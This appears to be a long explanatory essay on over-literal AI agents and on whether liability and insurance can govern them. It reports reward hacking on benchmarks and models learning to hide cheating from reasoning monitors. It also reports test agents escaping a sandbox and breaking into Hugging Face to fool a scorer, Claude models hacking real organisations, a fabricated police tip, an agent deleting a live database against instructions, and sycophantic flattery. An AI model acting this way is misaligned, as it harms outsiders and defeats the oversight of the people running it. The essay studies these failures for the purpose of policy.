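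Evidence on whether more capable models cheat more often is mixed. They cheated less on SpecBench, a benchmark Rogero cites. Cursor found that they generally cheated more, though OpenAI's models were an exception. More capable models also generally cheated more on another benchmark, ImpossibleBench, where Anthropic's were the exception. Comparisons are difficult partly because a better model may have less need to cheat on an old test. Another study in the survey found that models that behave well on standard tasks may start cheating again on harder versions. A fair comparison would give each model tasks that it finds equally difficult.

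Older arguments about AI risk assumed a much more extreme literalism. In one version of a thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, a very powerful AI has the goal of making exactly one million paperclips. It makes them but can never be completely certain of its count, so it turns the whole solar system into equipment for recounting them.

Salib and Goldstein argue in AI Frontiers' *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky* (2025) that current models don't seem to maximise anything. Chatbots first learn by imitating human writing, so they pick up broadly human goals along with human knowledge. But Salib and Goldstein warn that this may change, because reasoning models such as o3 go through a second stage of training that rewards correct answers to problems a computer can check. AlphaZero, a program that mastered board games, learned in a similar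 way and developed strategies that people found alien.

METR published its findings on o3 two weeks later, and they fit a limited form of the warning. The model cheated to get a good score on its task, but METR's examples don't show it seizing resources to make that score more certain. In the vending tests, models did try to accumulate as much money as possible, but that was their assignment. The evidence supports concern about systems that do real damage while pursuing an ordinary goal, but it doesn't show that they would go as far as ending the world to achieve it.

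### What reduces the cheating

Developers can reduce cheating by making tests harder to exploit, but they rarely eliminate it. When the Qwen team at the Chinese company Alibaba blocked commands that let its agents find solutions online, the agents tried to get the same material with other commands. Developers can also limit how far training moves a system from a trusted pattern of behaviour. *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking* (Laidlaw, 2025) reports that a method of this kind outperformed existing ones in realistic simulations. However, a system that stays close to familiar behaviour may also miss good new solutions.

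Anthropic had some success with a counterintuitive method called inoculation prompting. During training, the developer tells the model that exploiting the tests is acceptable. A model that then exploits them is following instructions, so it doesn't learn to break rules. The developer still finds out which tests are faulty. Researchers don't fully understand why this works. It also has known gaps, and Anthropic recommends combining it with other protections.

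Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and a second AI model can monitor that reasoning for signs of cheating. In a pilot with METR, OpenAI ran such a monitor on 2,752 past requests to o3 and shared 25 of the results, and METR confirmed by hand that the monitor had identified real cases. Outsiders can therefore check a company's models without seeing most of its data. But punishing a model during training whenever the monitor catches it cheating may be the riskiest remedy, because the model can learn to keep cheating and leave it out of its written reasoning. METR would prefer developers to fix the faulty test. It adds that if blatant cheating disappeared, researchers would have to look harder for hidden cheating before concluding that the problem was solved.

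## What over-literal systems have done in the world

A model that cheats in a sealed test makes the result unreliable, but it harms nobody outside the company that ran the test. In 2026 several tests turned out not to be sealed, and models trying to pass them broke into the computers of uninvolved organisations. Agents have also destroyed data while working for customers, and products that pursue clicks or approval may have done slower harm to far more people.

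### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack software. It used a benchmark called ExploitGym, in which a model must exploit a weakness in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of text, known as the flag. OpenAI had relaxed the safeguards that normally make its models refuse such work, to see their full ability. It meant to keep the models off the internet.

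The agents left the test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company's models had never solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks, and some of those 198 may have no solution. Agents that got stuck rarely gave up. An internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release did most of the damage, but GPT-5.6 Sol, which is now on sale, also took part. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research investigated at OpenAI's request and found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages and about 700 of them had joined the attack.

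OpenAI (2026) first said the agents were after the test answers, but METR and Redwood found that the agents could already produce the flag for any task without solving it. Some had read online that the scorer would also check whether they had exploited the intended weakness. They broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, so that they could fool it. The version of the scorer that OpenAI was using made no such check, so the break-in did not raise their scores.

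The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one, and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. They also obtained credentials and some internal data. Outside Hugging Face, they got into a system belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, and used exposed passwords or keys to enter four accounts on other services. Inside OpenAI, they were able to read 956 stored secrets.

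Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence of tampering with the public models and datasets on its platform, and the company verified that the software it distributes was clean. Other developers build Hugging Face's files into their own products, so a malicious change could have spread widely. According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, the company later found no bulk copying from its databases, but this finding covers only the logs and machines it examined. OpenAI said the incident did not affect its customers' data. None of these accounts estimates the cost of the damage, though Hugging Face had to rebuild machines, replace credentials and bring in outside investigators.

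OpenAI had several chances to prevent the attack. In late May an internal team saw agents reaching the internet when they weren't allowed to. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, and the staff on call decided the test could continue. In early July the agents' activity knocked out an internal service. OpenAI repaired it and resumed testing, but the people managing the repair did not understand what the earlier sightings meant. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing whose system was responsible. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was safe. It traced the attack to its own agents on 20 July.

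Poor safeguards therefore explain much of what happened, but the objective contributed too. OpenAI found that training had sometimes rewarded models for getting around their environment, which is what causes the cheating in ordinary tests. OpenAI had also given the agents a lot of computing time and no acceptable way to report that a task was impossible.

### Whether the agents went "rogue"

Many headlines said the OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face had gone rogue. Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, rejected the word. "It was asked to do something, and it did it," he told Stokel-Walker (2026) in *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*. He thinks the agent simply cheated. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, thinks "rogue" is fair if it means behaviour far outside what OpenAI intended. He said hacking another company was "definitely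 on the list of not okay" ways to finish the task.

Neither of them thinks the system had turned malicious. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". The two disagree about what the assignment allowed. OpenAI's report left out the exact prompt, so outsiders can't check the wording. But OpenAI published some of the agents' written reasoning, and it supports Hobbhahn. In one passage, an agent described the attack on Hugging Face as "arguably unauthorized" and possibly outside the scope of the task, then returned to the goal. It is hard to argue that an agent that wrote this before going ahead was only following instructions.

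If Hobbhahn is right, developers have to improve containment, write clearer instructions, and train their systems to give up when the only remaining way to reach a goal is one that nobody would permit. The first two measures would be enough if Woodward were right.

### Other tests that reached real companies

OpenAI's admission on 21 July prompted Anthropic to search its own records, starting on 23 July. Within a day, Anthropic had found three cases in which Claude models had broken into real organisations during security tests. It describes them in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

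| Model | Damage | Response to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data | Recognised that the system was real, but did not stop |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems, then took a security company's credentials | Suspected that it was on the real internet, then reasoned that it was in a simulation |
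| Internal research model | Broke into one company's application | Concluded that the target was real and stopped |

Anthropic had told all three models that they were in a simulation with no internet access. This was false because of a misunderstanding with the outside firm that built the tests. Anthropic therefore considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than a fault in the models. That is fair to the research model but too generous to Opus 4.7, which identified the system as real in all four of its runs and attacked anyway, sometimes reasoning that a real company must be part of the exercise.

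The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the intrusion, so these cases might have gone uncounted if Anthropic had not looked.

It is hard to say how often models do this. Anthropic's first search covered 141,006 test runs, and models broke into real systems in six of them, or about 1 in 23,500. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports a fourth incident, from January, that the first search had missed. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe. This is reassuring, though Claude did much of the checking itself.

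The rate was very different in a test by the UK AI Security Institute, where Mythos 5 went beyond what the test allowed and affected real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). That is about one run in five, though with so few runs the true rate could be anywhere from about 11% to 35%. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, whereas only about 2% of the 481 million transcripts contained enough signs of internet access for Anthropic to examine them more closely. The institute's figure is therefore a better guide to what happens when a company gives a capable hacking agent an open internet connection and no safeguards, but neither figure applies to a customer using a chatbot to write emails.

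### A false tip and a deleted database

Some failures did not involve hacking. On 9 October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had submitted sensitive forms on real websites, run commands on an outside server and bypassed restrictions on paid data. Some of the sites belonged to American federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic said the cases had "minimal real-world impact".

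In the best-known case, Claude Haiku 4.5 had the job of inventing example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carrying them out. On 18 July it came to a site where the public can send Philadelphia police information about unsolved murders. It submitted a tip in which it claimed to recall someone "matching the description" near the scene, although the site contained no description of a suspect.

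According to a passage quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, "but the instructions did not rule out form submissions". A person would have known, without being told, that inventing evidence about a murder was wrong. The model sent the tip partly because the instructions tried to list everything it should not do, and partly because there was no check before it sent a form to a real organisation.

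Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, and told the police nine days later, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). The website had marked the tip as spam, so no detective spent time on it, but the police still called the delay "unacceptable". According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Anthropic has attributed most of the behaviour in its report to "persistence", meaning that Claude works around an obstacle instead of stopping. That doesn't explain the false tip very well, since the model faced no obstacle.

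In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with a coding agent from the company Replit and had told it to make no more changes without his permission. The agent deleted his live database, which held records on 1,206 executives and nearly 1,200 companies. It then told him that he couldn't recover the data, but he did. Replit's chief executive apologised and promised to separate customers' test databases from their live ones automatically.

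The missing separation was a failure of safeguards, and the agent had also ignored a clear instruction. It is less certain that a flawed objective was to blame. The agent may just have misread a fault and tried to repair it, which would be an ordinary error rather than over-literal pursuit of a goal. Human engineers also delete databases by mistake. In 2017 an engineer at GitLab, a company that hosts software projects, accidentally deleted its live database while fixing another problem, and about six hours of customers' data were permanently lost. The test of marginal risk is whether agents delete databases more often, or do more damage, than engineers with the same access.

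### Feeds and flattery

The software that ranks posts on social networks is cruder than any of these agents, but it affects many more people. Platforms often use predicted engagement, such as clicks, replies and likes, as a proxy for what users value, but people will click on things they would rather not have seen.

Smitha Milli and colleagues tested engagement as a proxy on Twitter in February 2023 and published the results in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2025). For each of about 800 users, they collected the top tweets from the algorithm's feed and from a purely chronological one. They showed the user both sets in random order and asked questions about each tweet. Among political tweets, 62% of those the algorithm chose expressed anger, compared with 52% of the chronological ones. For hostility towards the other political side,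 the figures were 46% and 38%.

Users said the algorithm's political tweets made them feel worse about their opponents, and they didn't prefer those tweets to those in the chronological feed. Across all topics, they did slightly prefer the algorithm's choices. So the proxy matched what people wanted tolerably well overall, but poorly for politics.

Lasting effects are harder to find. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (2023), Andrew Guess and colleagues gave consenting Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months around the 2020 American election. The users spent much less time on the platforms, but their political polarisation did not measurably change. Three months may be too short to undo years of habit, or algorithmic ranking may affect people's politics less than its critics believe.

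In March 2026 two American juries found against social media companies. A New Mexico jury decided that Meta had broken the state's consumer protection law in a case about children's safety, with penalties of $375 million. A Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing their products and awarded $6 million to a young woman who said she had become addicted to them as a child. These verdicts are evidence that design choices hurt particular people. They are much weaker evidence about ranking, because the juries considered many features and company decisions together, and a verdict about one user can't measure the harm to millions.

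Chatbots can pursue approval in the same way. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and users soon noticed that it praised almost anything they wrote. Some posted conversations in which it applauded absurd business plans or a decision to stop taking medication. OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days. It explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had weakened the signals that limited flattery. Some expert testers had thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because its test results looked good and users in a trial seemed to like it.

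Nobody measured what those few days of flattery did to ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users, but experiments give some idea of the likely harm. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Myra Cheng and colleagues found that people who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering chatbot became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. Participants also rated the flattering answers as better. A company that relies on customers' ratings would therefore have trouble noticing this harm, and might lose customers by correcting it.

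### Small damage and near misses

The measured losses are modest. Lemkin recovered his database, the Philadelphia tip went into a spam folder, and the intruders at Hugging Face apparently altered nothing the public uses. AI-assisted fraud has probably cost far more, even allowing for scams that would have happened anyway. Most of the break-ins occurred in tests with safeguards switched off, and Anthropic says the protections on its public models would have blocked what its models did. A sceptic can reasonably conclude that over-literal agents have so far been a minor source of harm to outsiders.

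OpenAI nevertheless calls the Hugging Face incident a "warning shot", and aviation has good reason to take such warnings seriously. In the autumn of 1974, a United Airlines crew approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, misunderstood their clearance to land and narrowly missed a mountain. United warned its own pilots but had no system for telling other airlines. Six weeks later, a TWA crew made the same mistake and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people aboard. The United States set up a confidential national reporting system for aviation in 1976.

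The earliest known break-in by an Anthropic model happened in January 2026. If the company had noticed and published it, OpenAI would have had six months to check its own tests. After OpenAI published its findings, Anthropic found its three cases in three days, and Meta also disclosed that its models had hacked real systems. Information about near misses was useful to other companies. But OpenAI staff had seen some of the warning signs and let the tests continue, so collecting reports achieves little unless someone has the authority and the will to act on them.

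Near misses can also mislead. Before an explosion killed 15 people at BP's Texas City refinery in 2005, managers had taken comfort from a falling rate of personal injuries. But slips and falls have different causes from explosions, so a drop in injuries did not mean that an explosion was less likely. Similarly, a large number of false web forms would not be much evidence of how likely an agent is to disable a hospital.

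We can learn most about future disasters from near misses in which only luck prevented harm. At Philadelphia, a spam filter worked as intended. The malicious software that Mythos 5 published was online for about an hour before the registry's security systems removed it. That was also a partial success for ordinary defences, as Kapoor and Narayanan would expect, but during that hour the software ran on whichever systems happened to install it. Luck also affected whom OpenAI's agents attacked. Hobbhahn thinks the company was lucky that they hit another AI firm and not ordinary people. The firm had capable security staff who caught the intrusion within days, which a small clinic might not have managed.

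These near misses justify low-burden measures, such as limits on what agents can access during tests, but they don't show how likely a much larger accident is.

### The data that would settle it

Incident databases count these failures no better than they count misuse. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) combines the break-ins at three organisations into one entry, while AI Incident Database's *Claude* gives the Opus 4.7 case its own entry. METR's Frontier Risk Report (May 2026) documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. These incidents show that the problem is not confined to one company, but nobody can calculate a rate without knowing how many tasks the agents attempted.

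METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and to let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones. A useful log would record, for each incident, who was affected, how they were harmed, how long the failure went unnoticed, and whether training, the instruction or missing safeguards caused it. It would also cover models that companies use only internally. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that European reporting rules may not cover the unreleased model that did most of the damage.

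Independent reviewers should also examine a random sample of sessions in which agents had access to real systems. Even a clean result would have limits. If reviewers find no serious harm in n sessions, the true rate could still be as high as about

3/n,

which is the upper end of a 95% confidence interval. A million clean sessions would be compatible with three serious incidents per million. If people ran 100 million sessions a day, an invented figure, that could mean 300 serious incidents daily. A sample large enough to rule out rare disasters would be impractical, but a much smaller one could measure deleted files, unwanted forms and unauthorised access well enough to compare agents with human workers.

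Repeating the exercise each year would show whether failures per session fall as models improve, and whether companies with more near misses go on to cause more damage. If agent use grew tenfold while serious harm to outsiders stayed near zero, the sceptics would have a strong case. If harm grew as fast as use, or if near misses at a company reliably came before losses there, regulators would have good grounds to act on near misses without waiting for a disaster. A log of incidents would help little with feeds and chatbots, because no single post or compliment does noticeable damage. Platforms would instead have to let researchers assign willing users to different rankings or reward settings for a year or more, then measure their sleep, mood and relationships as well as their clicks.

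## Whether lawsuits and insurance are enough

Hugging Face had to clean up after OpenAI's agents broke in. If OpenAI had to pay for the repairs, it would have a financial reason to contain its agents, even without a rule specifying how. Vice President Vance was relying on this incentive when he proposed trying product liability law before new regulation. The incentive works only if companies expect to pay for the harm they cause.

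### How the prospect of paying deters

Liability gives companies a financial reason to prevent harm. Suppose an AI agent has a 1 in 10 chance of deleting a customer's records, which would cost the customer $1 million, and a $20,000 backup would prevent the loss. A company that must compensate the customer expects to pay $100,000 without the backup, so it buys one, whereas a company that never has to pay saves $20,000 by going without.

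Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, worked out when this incentive is too weak. Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, assumed that society wants a company to choose its spending on precautions, x, so as to minimise

x + p(x) × h,

where h is the harm an accident would do and p(x) is the chance of one, which falls as spending rises. Under liability, the company instead minimises

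x + p(x) × q × min(h, y).

Here q is the chance that victims sue, and y is the company's assets. A company can't pay more than it has, so if sued it pays min(h, y), the smaller of the harm and its assets. If victims always sue and the company can always pay in full, the two expressions are identical and liability alone produces the right amount of care.

Suppose a firm worth $10 billion has a 1% chance of causing $100 billion of harm. The expected harm is $1 billion, but the firm expects to pay only $100 million because it can't pay more than it is worth. A $200 million safety measure that halved the chance of the accident would prevent $500 million of expected harm, so society should want it. But it would save the firm only $50 million, so a firm that considered only its own finances would not buy it. If victims had only an even chance of suing, the saving would fall to $25 million.

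Liability gives larger firms a stronger incentive to prevent harm because they can pay for more of it. Google could cover the damage from another cyberattack like NotPetya, about $10 billion, while a start-up selling a modified open model could not. But once a disaster is big enough to bankrupt a company, the company would pay no more for one ten times worse.

### When advance rules do better

In a second paper, Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, identified four factors that determine whether liability or advance rules work better:

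- whether the government or the private parties know more about the risk
- whether the injurer could pay for the harm
- whether the injurer might escape a lawsuit
- what each system costs to run.

A developer usually knows more than a government about how its systems fail, because it has the training records and can see what its agents do. This favours liability when systems pursue goals too literally, since the developer can choose the cheapest fix. But the developer's staff have to understand what they are seeing, and OpenAI's staff did not in the weeks before the Hugging Face break-in. Knowledge about misuse is more divided, because developers can spot suspicious accounts but intelligence agencies know more about which groups want a biological weapon. Shavell's model allows for this division, and a rule can help when the regulator knows of a danger that companies underestimate.

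The second factor, ability to pay, makes liability look less adequate for misuse. A swindler who has spent the money can't compensate his victims. The developer of the voice generator he used probably could, since the average AI-related complaint to the FBI involved about $40,000, but no developer could pay for an engineered epidemic. Agents that pursue goals too literally have so far done damage that any large developer could cover, but that would change if companies put them in charge of power grids.

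Both kinds of harm often don't lead to lawsuits. Fraud victims rarely learn which program cloned a voice, and nobody keeps central records of what people do with open models. Victims of agents may not notice anything. Some organisations learned from Anthropic that its models had broken into their systems. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an *MIT Technology Review* article, says OpenAI's agents also hijacked a German wiki and the coding platform RubyGems in May. OpenAI did not disclose either incident until outside researchers found it.

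Companies have to comply with a rule all the time, but lawsuits happen only after someone gets hurt, so liability is cheap for rare harms that are big enough to sue over. It is a poor remedy for a stolen concert ticket or a $2,000 scam, because a lawyer would cost more than the loss. Customers can combine their claims if one fault in an AI agent hurts them all in the same way, but victims of unconnected swindlers mostly can't. Advance rules are cheaper to enforce when there are few companies to check. A regulator could test the handful of frontier models that appear each year, but not every business that uses one.

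These four factors favor liability when an AI agent damages an identifiable customer's property, and advance rules when misuse could kill thousands. Neither approach fits ordinary fraud well.

A government can also combine regulation with liability, which Shavell found was often best. In his model, the regulator can't tell companies apart, so a single standard makes the safest ones spend too much on safety and lets the most dangerous spend too little. Liability gives the dangerous ones a reason to exceed the standard, so the regulator can set it lower. Some light rules would also make lawsuits easier. If companies had to keep logs and notify the owner of any system their agents entered, more victims would know they had a claim.

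### The criminal between developer and victim

When a man clones a young woman's voice to rob her grandmother, prosecutors can charge him because he knew what he was doing. Most ordinary criminal statutes require such knowledge, according to the online journal Just Security. The company that made the voice generator didn't know about the call, so the grandmother would have to sue it for negligence, which means failing to take reasonable precautions.

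The company would answer that the swindler caused the loss. Courts often accept this defence when the crime was hard to foresee, but a landlord who ignores a broken lock after several burglaries may have to compensate the next victim. By the same reasoning, xAI is more likely to be held liable over Grok than the maker of a general chatbot that helped someone write a scam email. Grok's own account posted the sexual images, and xAI could foresee the requests for them after the first few days.

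Liability is harder to establish for open models. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, thinks Meta could plausibly be liable if terrorists built a bioweapon with a modified version of one of its models. The victims would still have to show which model the terrorists had used and that the attack would have failed without it. A court would have even less evidence about uplift than researchers do.

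### Whose intent counts when an agent breaks in

Nobody at OpenAI decided to attack Hugging Face, but hacking law assumes that a human intended the break-in, as Sokhansanj points out in *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?* (2026). The main American statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, covers people who intentionally access a computer without authorisation. According to *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026), no court has decided how to judge intent when an AI system causes the intrusion.

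These three lawyers think a prosecutor could use the Act's provision on recklessness, because OpenAI switched off safeguards on a capable hacking model that still had a route to the internet. But that provision covers reckless damage only if the access was intentional. They also cite Robert Morris, who was convicted after his self-copying program spread through university and military computers. An appeals court upheld his conviction in 1991. The comparison is imperfect because Morris wrote his program to enter other people's machines, while OpenAI meant to keep its agents offline.

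Intent is easier to prove when a company knows what its agent is doing. In March 2026 a federal judge barred the AI company Perplexity from using its agent to shop on Amazon for customers. The judge found "strong evidence" that Perplexity had broken the hacking law, according to Truth on the Market's *WarGames, Shopping Bots, and the Statute Trap*. Perplexity had kept using the agent on Amazon after Amazon told it to stop.

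Charging the company instead of its staff doesn't avoid the problem, because corporate guilt generally depends on the intent of particular employees, as Mondaq's *Agentic AI and the Looming Problem of Criminal Scienter* explains. Britain's 1990 hacking law may not cover companies that release such a system negligently or recklessly, according to Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face*.

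Negligence law fits AI agents better because it doesn't require intent. But the plaintiff still has to show which precaution the company should have taken, which is difficult while the industry has few settled safety practices. Strict liability would remove that burden, because a company would have to pay even if it had been careful. In *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, Porcaro (2026) argues that American courts already have a suitable category for activities whose risks no precaution can fully remove. The law professor Ryan Calo thinks courts that consider AI socially useful are unlikely to apply strict liability to its makers, according to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026).

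Proving that an AI agent caused harm may be easier than people assume. Law professor Anat Lior told Axios that if a self-driving car runs a red light, a court can infer fault without examining the software. Similarly, a log may show that an agent deleted a database, even if nobody can explain why it did so.

When an AI agent causes harm, it can be harder to divide the blame. In Australia, a man asked his agent to get him into a full fitness class, and it allegedly hacked the booking system and removed another customer. The man, the model's maker, the company that built the agent and the cloud provider might each blame the others. Courts divide responsibility in other accidents, so this is a reason to make liability rules clearer, not to abandon liability.

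### The lawsuits so far

The most active cases concern chatbots and self-harm. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of a mother's suit against Character.AI proceed. Her 14-year-old son had died by suicide after long exchanges with one of its chatbots. Character.AI and Google, which she had also sued, agreed in January 2026 to settle her case and several others. Settlements can compensate families, but they don't set a precedent for later cases.

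By August 2026 OpenAI faced a dozen lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to deaths, mental distress or public danger. In October, Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents families, announced three more, including one over the death of a 15-year-old. Eight states also sued OpenAI that month, alleging that ChatGPT had coached users to harm themselves or others, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026).

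These families have better evidence than someone who blames a social media feed, because they can often show a court the whole conversation. But suicide usually has several causes, and a transcript can't show what the person would have done without the chatbot. The suits may already have influenced OpenAI, which introduced parental controls about a month after the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued it in August 2025. Bad publicity was also pushing the company to act, so we can't tell how much the threat of damages contributed.

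The Hugging Face break-in has produced much less litigation. The company reported the attack to law enforcement, but its chief executive, Clément Delangue, later said he would not take legal action for the time being. He also said American law needed amending to deal with such attacks, according to eNCA's *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?*. In *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?*, Combs quotes the AI researcher Timnit Gebru, who would have expected "someone would go to prison or something".

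More than a dozen state attorneys general asked OpenAI to preserve documents about the attack, so a government case remains possible. Without a ruling, lawyers are still debating the basic questions. In November 2026, scholars at a Harvard Law School forum discussed what the attack shows about how government should respond (*When AI goes rogue, who should keep it in check?*, Harvard Law Today, 2026).

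Hugging Face's restraint shows a weakness in relying on victims to sue. A victim may prefer to keep good relations with a powerful firm in its own industry, which leaves other potential victims less protected. Damage to the offender's reputation might still punish it. *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026) quotes the security researcher Jake Williams, who called the attack a "total loss of trust moment" and asked why any business would give OpenAI sensitive data again. But customers mostly leave a company that has hurt them or might do so, and Hugging Face was a bystander. Incidents that stay secret also don't damage a company's reputation.

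On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and three other nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. The nonprofits want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models, according to ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies on past break-ins and the companies' own warnings of catastrophe. The groups allege that the companies are endangering public health and interfering with people's use of their property, including computers.

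California's unfair competition law lets private plaintiffs seek court orders and the return of money, but not damages. They must also have lost money or property themselves, which is probably why the nonprofits say they had to divert resources from other work. If the nonprofits won, a judge would be setting a rule in advance, with no staff to test models or decide when development could safely resume.

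Some of the government suits also ask for rules set in advance. The eight states want to bar OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that they are aligned with human values. Florida sued OpenAI in June, and in September it asked a judge to stop the company from developing new models without outside oversight. OpenAI then said it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards. Coxon also resigned that month, so Florida's request may not have been the reason for the pause.

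### What insurers will cover

Insurance can strengthen liability, because an insurer can charge risky companies more and require precautions before covering them. But some insurers are withdrawing coverage for AI. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard wording for many American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general business liability policies. The insurer W. R. Berkley had already drafted a much broader exclusion for several other kinds of policy.

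The exclusions may exist because insurers have too few past claims to set a price, rather than because they expect huge losses. Insurers also can't easily estimate a liability when courts haven't decided who owes it, and they worry about many claims arriving together. Suppose 10,000 businesses each have a 1% chance a year of losing $1 million because of AI. If the losses are independent, the insurer can expect about 100 claims a year and will rarely see more than 130. If all the businesses use the same model and one fault affects all of them, the average cost is still $100 million a year, but a single bad year costs $10 billion.

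Other insurers see a business opportunity. In 2025 the start-up Armilla began selling cover, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, for losses from AI tools that perform worse than they should. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, also a start-up, combines insurance for AI agents with audits against a safety standard. These products suggest that insurers will cover failures they can test for if the policy limits the payout. Liability and insurance together may therefore handle many ordinary agent errors with little help from a regulator.

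Anthropic warned in its stock market filing that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed the capacity of the insurance industry. *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) also reports that Anthropic's insurance did not fully cover a $1.5 billion copyright settlement. Companies list remote dangers in these filings partly to protect themselves from shareholders' lawsuits. The warning is therefore weak evidence that a catastrophe is likely, but better evidence that nobody has arranged to pay for one.

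### Making companies pay for near misses

Weil, a law professor, wants liability to be the main way of governing AI. He argues that a regulator must guess the right precautions in advance, while a jury can examine a failure after it happens. Regulators are good at requiring established safety practices, but nobody yet knows how to make very capable AI reliably safe. Strict liability would give a company a reason to look for better methods, because it would pay for accidents even after taking every customary precaution.

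Weil accepts that current law is too weak, a point he repeated in October 2026 in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*. His most original proposal addresses catastrophes that would bankrupt the company responsible. Since nobody could collect damages afterwards, he would have courts award punitive damages, on top of compensation, when an AI system causes a smaller harm in a way that could easily have been much worse.

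In Weil's example, an AI system that runs a drug trial deceives and pressures people into taking part, and hides this from its supervisors. The drug then injures 100 participants, who each suffer $100,000 of harm, or $10 million in total. Suppose the jury decides that using the system also carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of that risk was

0.002 × $1 trillion = $2 billion,

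so each participant would receive $20 million in punitive damages as well as compensation.

Existing law would make such an award difficult. American courts usually require malice or recklessness for punitive damages, and the Supreme Court said in 2003 that few awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. This one would be 200 times the compensation. Weil thinks state courts or legislatures could relax the requirement of malice or recklessness, but they can't change the constitutional limit on the size of awards.

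The amount would also depend heavily on the jury's guess about the risk of catastrophe. If the jury put it at 0.02%, the punitive damages would fall from $2 billion to $200 million. Weil replies that any policy for reducing risk relies on such an estimate, at least implicitly, and that the jury knows more than a regulator did beforehand. The jury does know more about how the system failed, but it has to name a sum. A regulator considering a cheap safety test can use break-even analysis, which requires only a rough lower limit on the risk.

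Another difficulty is that the $2 billion award matches the expected harm only if a near miss and a successful lawsuit are certain to follow. If the chance of that is only 1 in 10, the award would have to be $20 billion to create the same incentive, which is twice what the $10 billion firm could pay.

Companies might also respond by preventing the small accidents that lead to lawsuits without reducing the risk of a catastrophe. In an online discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil acknowledges this danger and says punitive damages should depend heavily on how closely the small harm is linked to the catastrophic one. That is sensible, but the jury would also have to estimate how strong that link is. He also concedes that the proposal fails if near misses are unlikely to come before a catastrophe.

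Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung think liability should mainly fill gaps until governments introduce proper regulation. They worry that courts move too slowly, that overconfident developers will ignore the threat of lawsuits, and that strict liability may discourage innovation. *The Case for AI Liability* (Weil, 2025) reports an objection from Kevin Frazier, a fellow at the University of Texas law school, that different liability rules in each state would stifle innovation and put small developers at a disadvantage.

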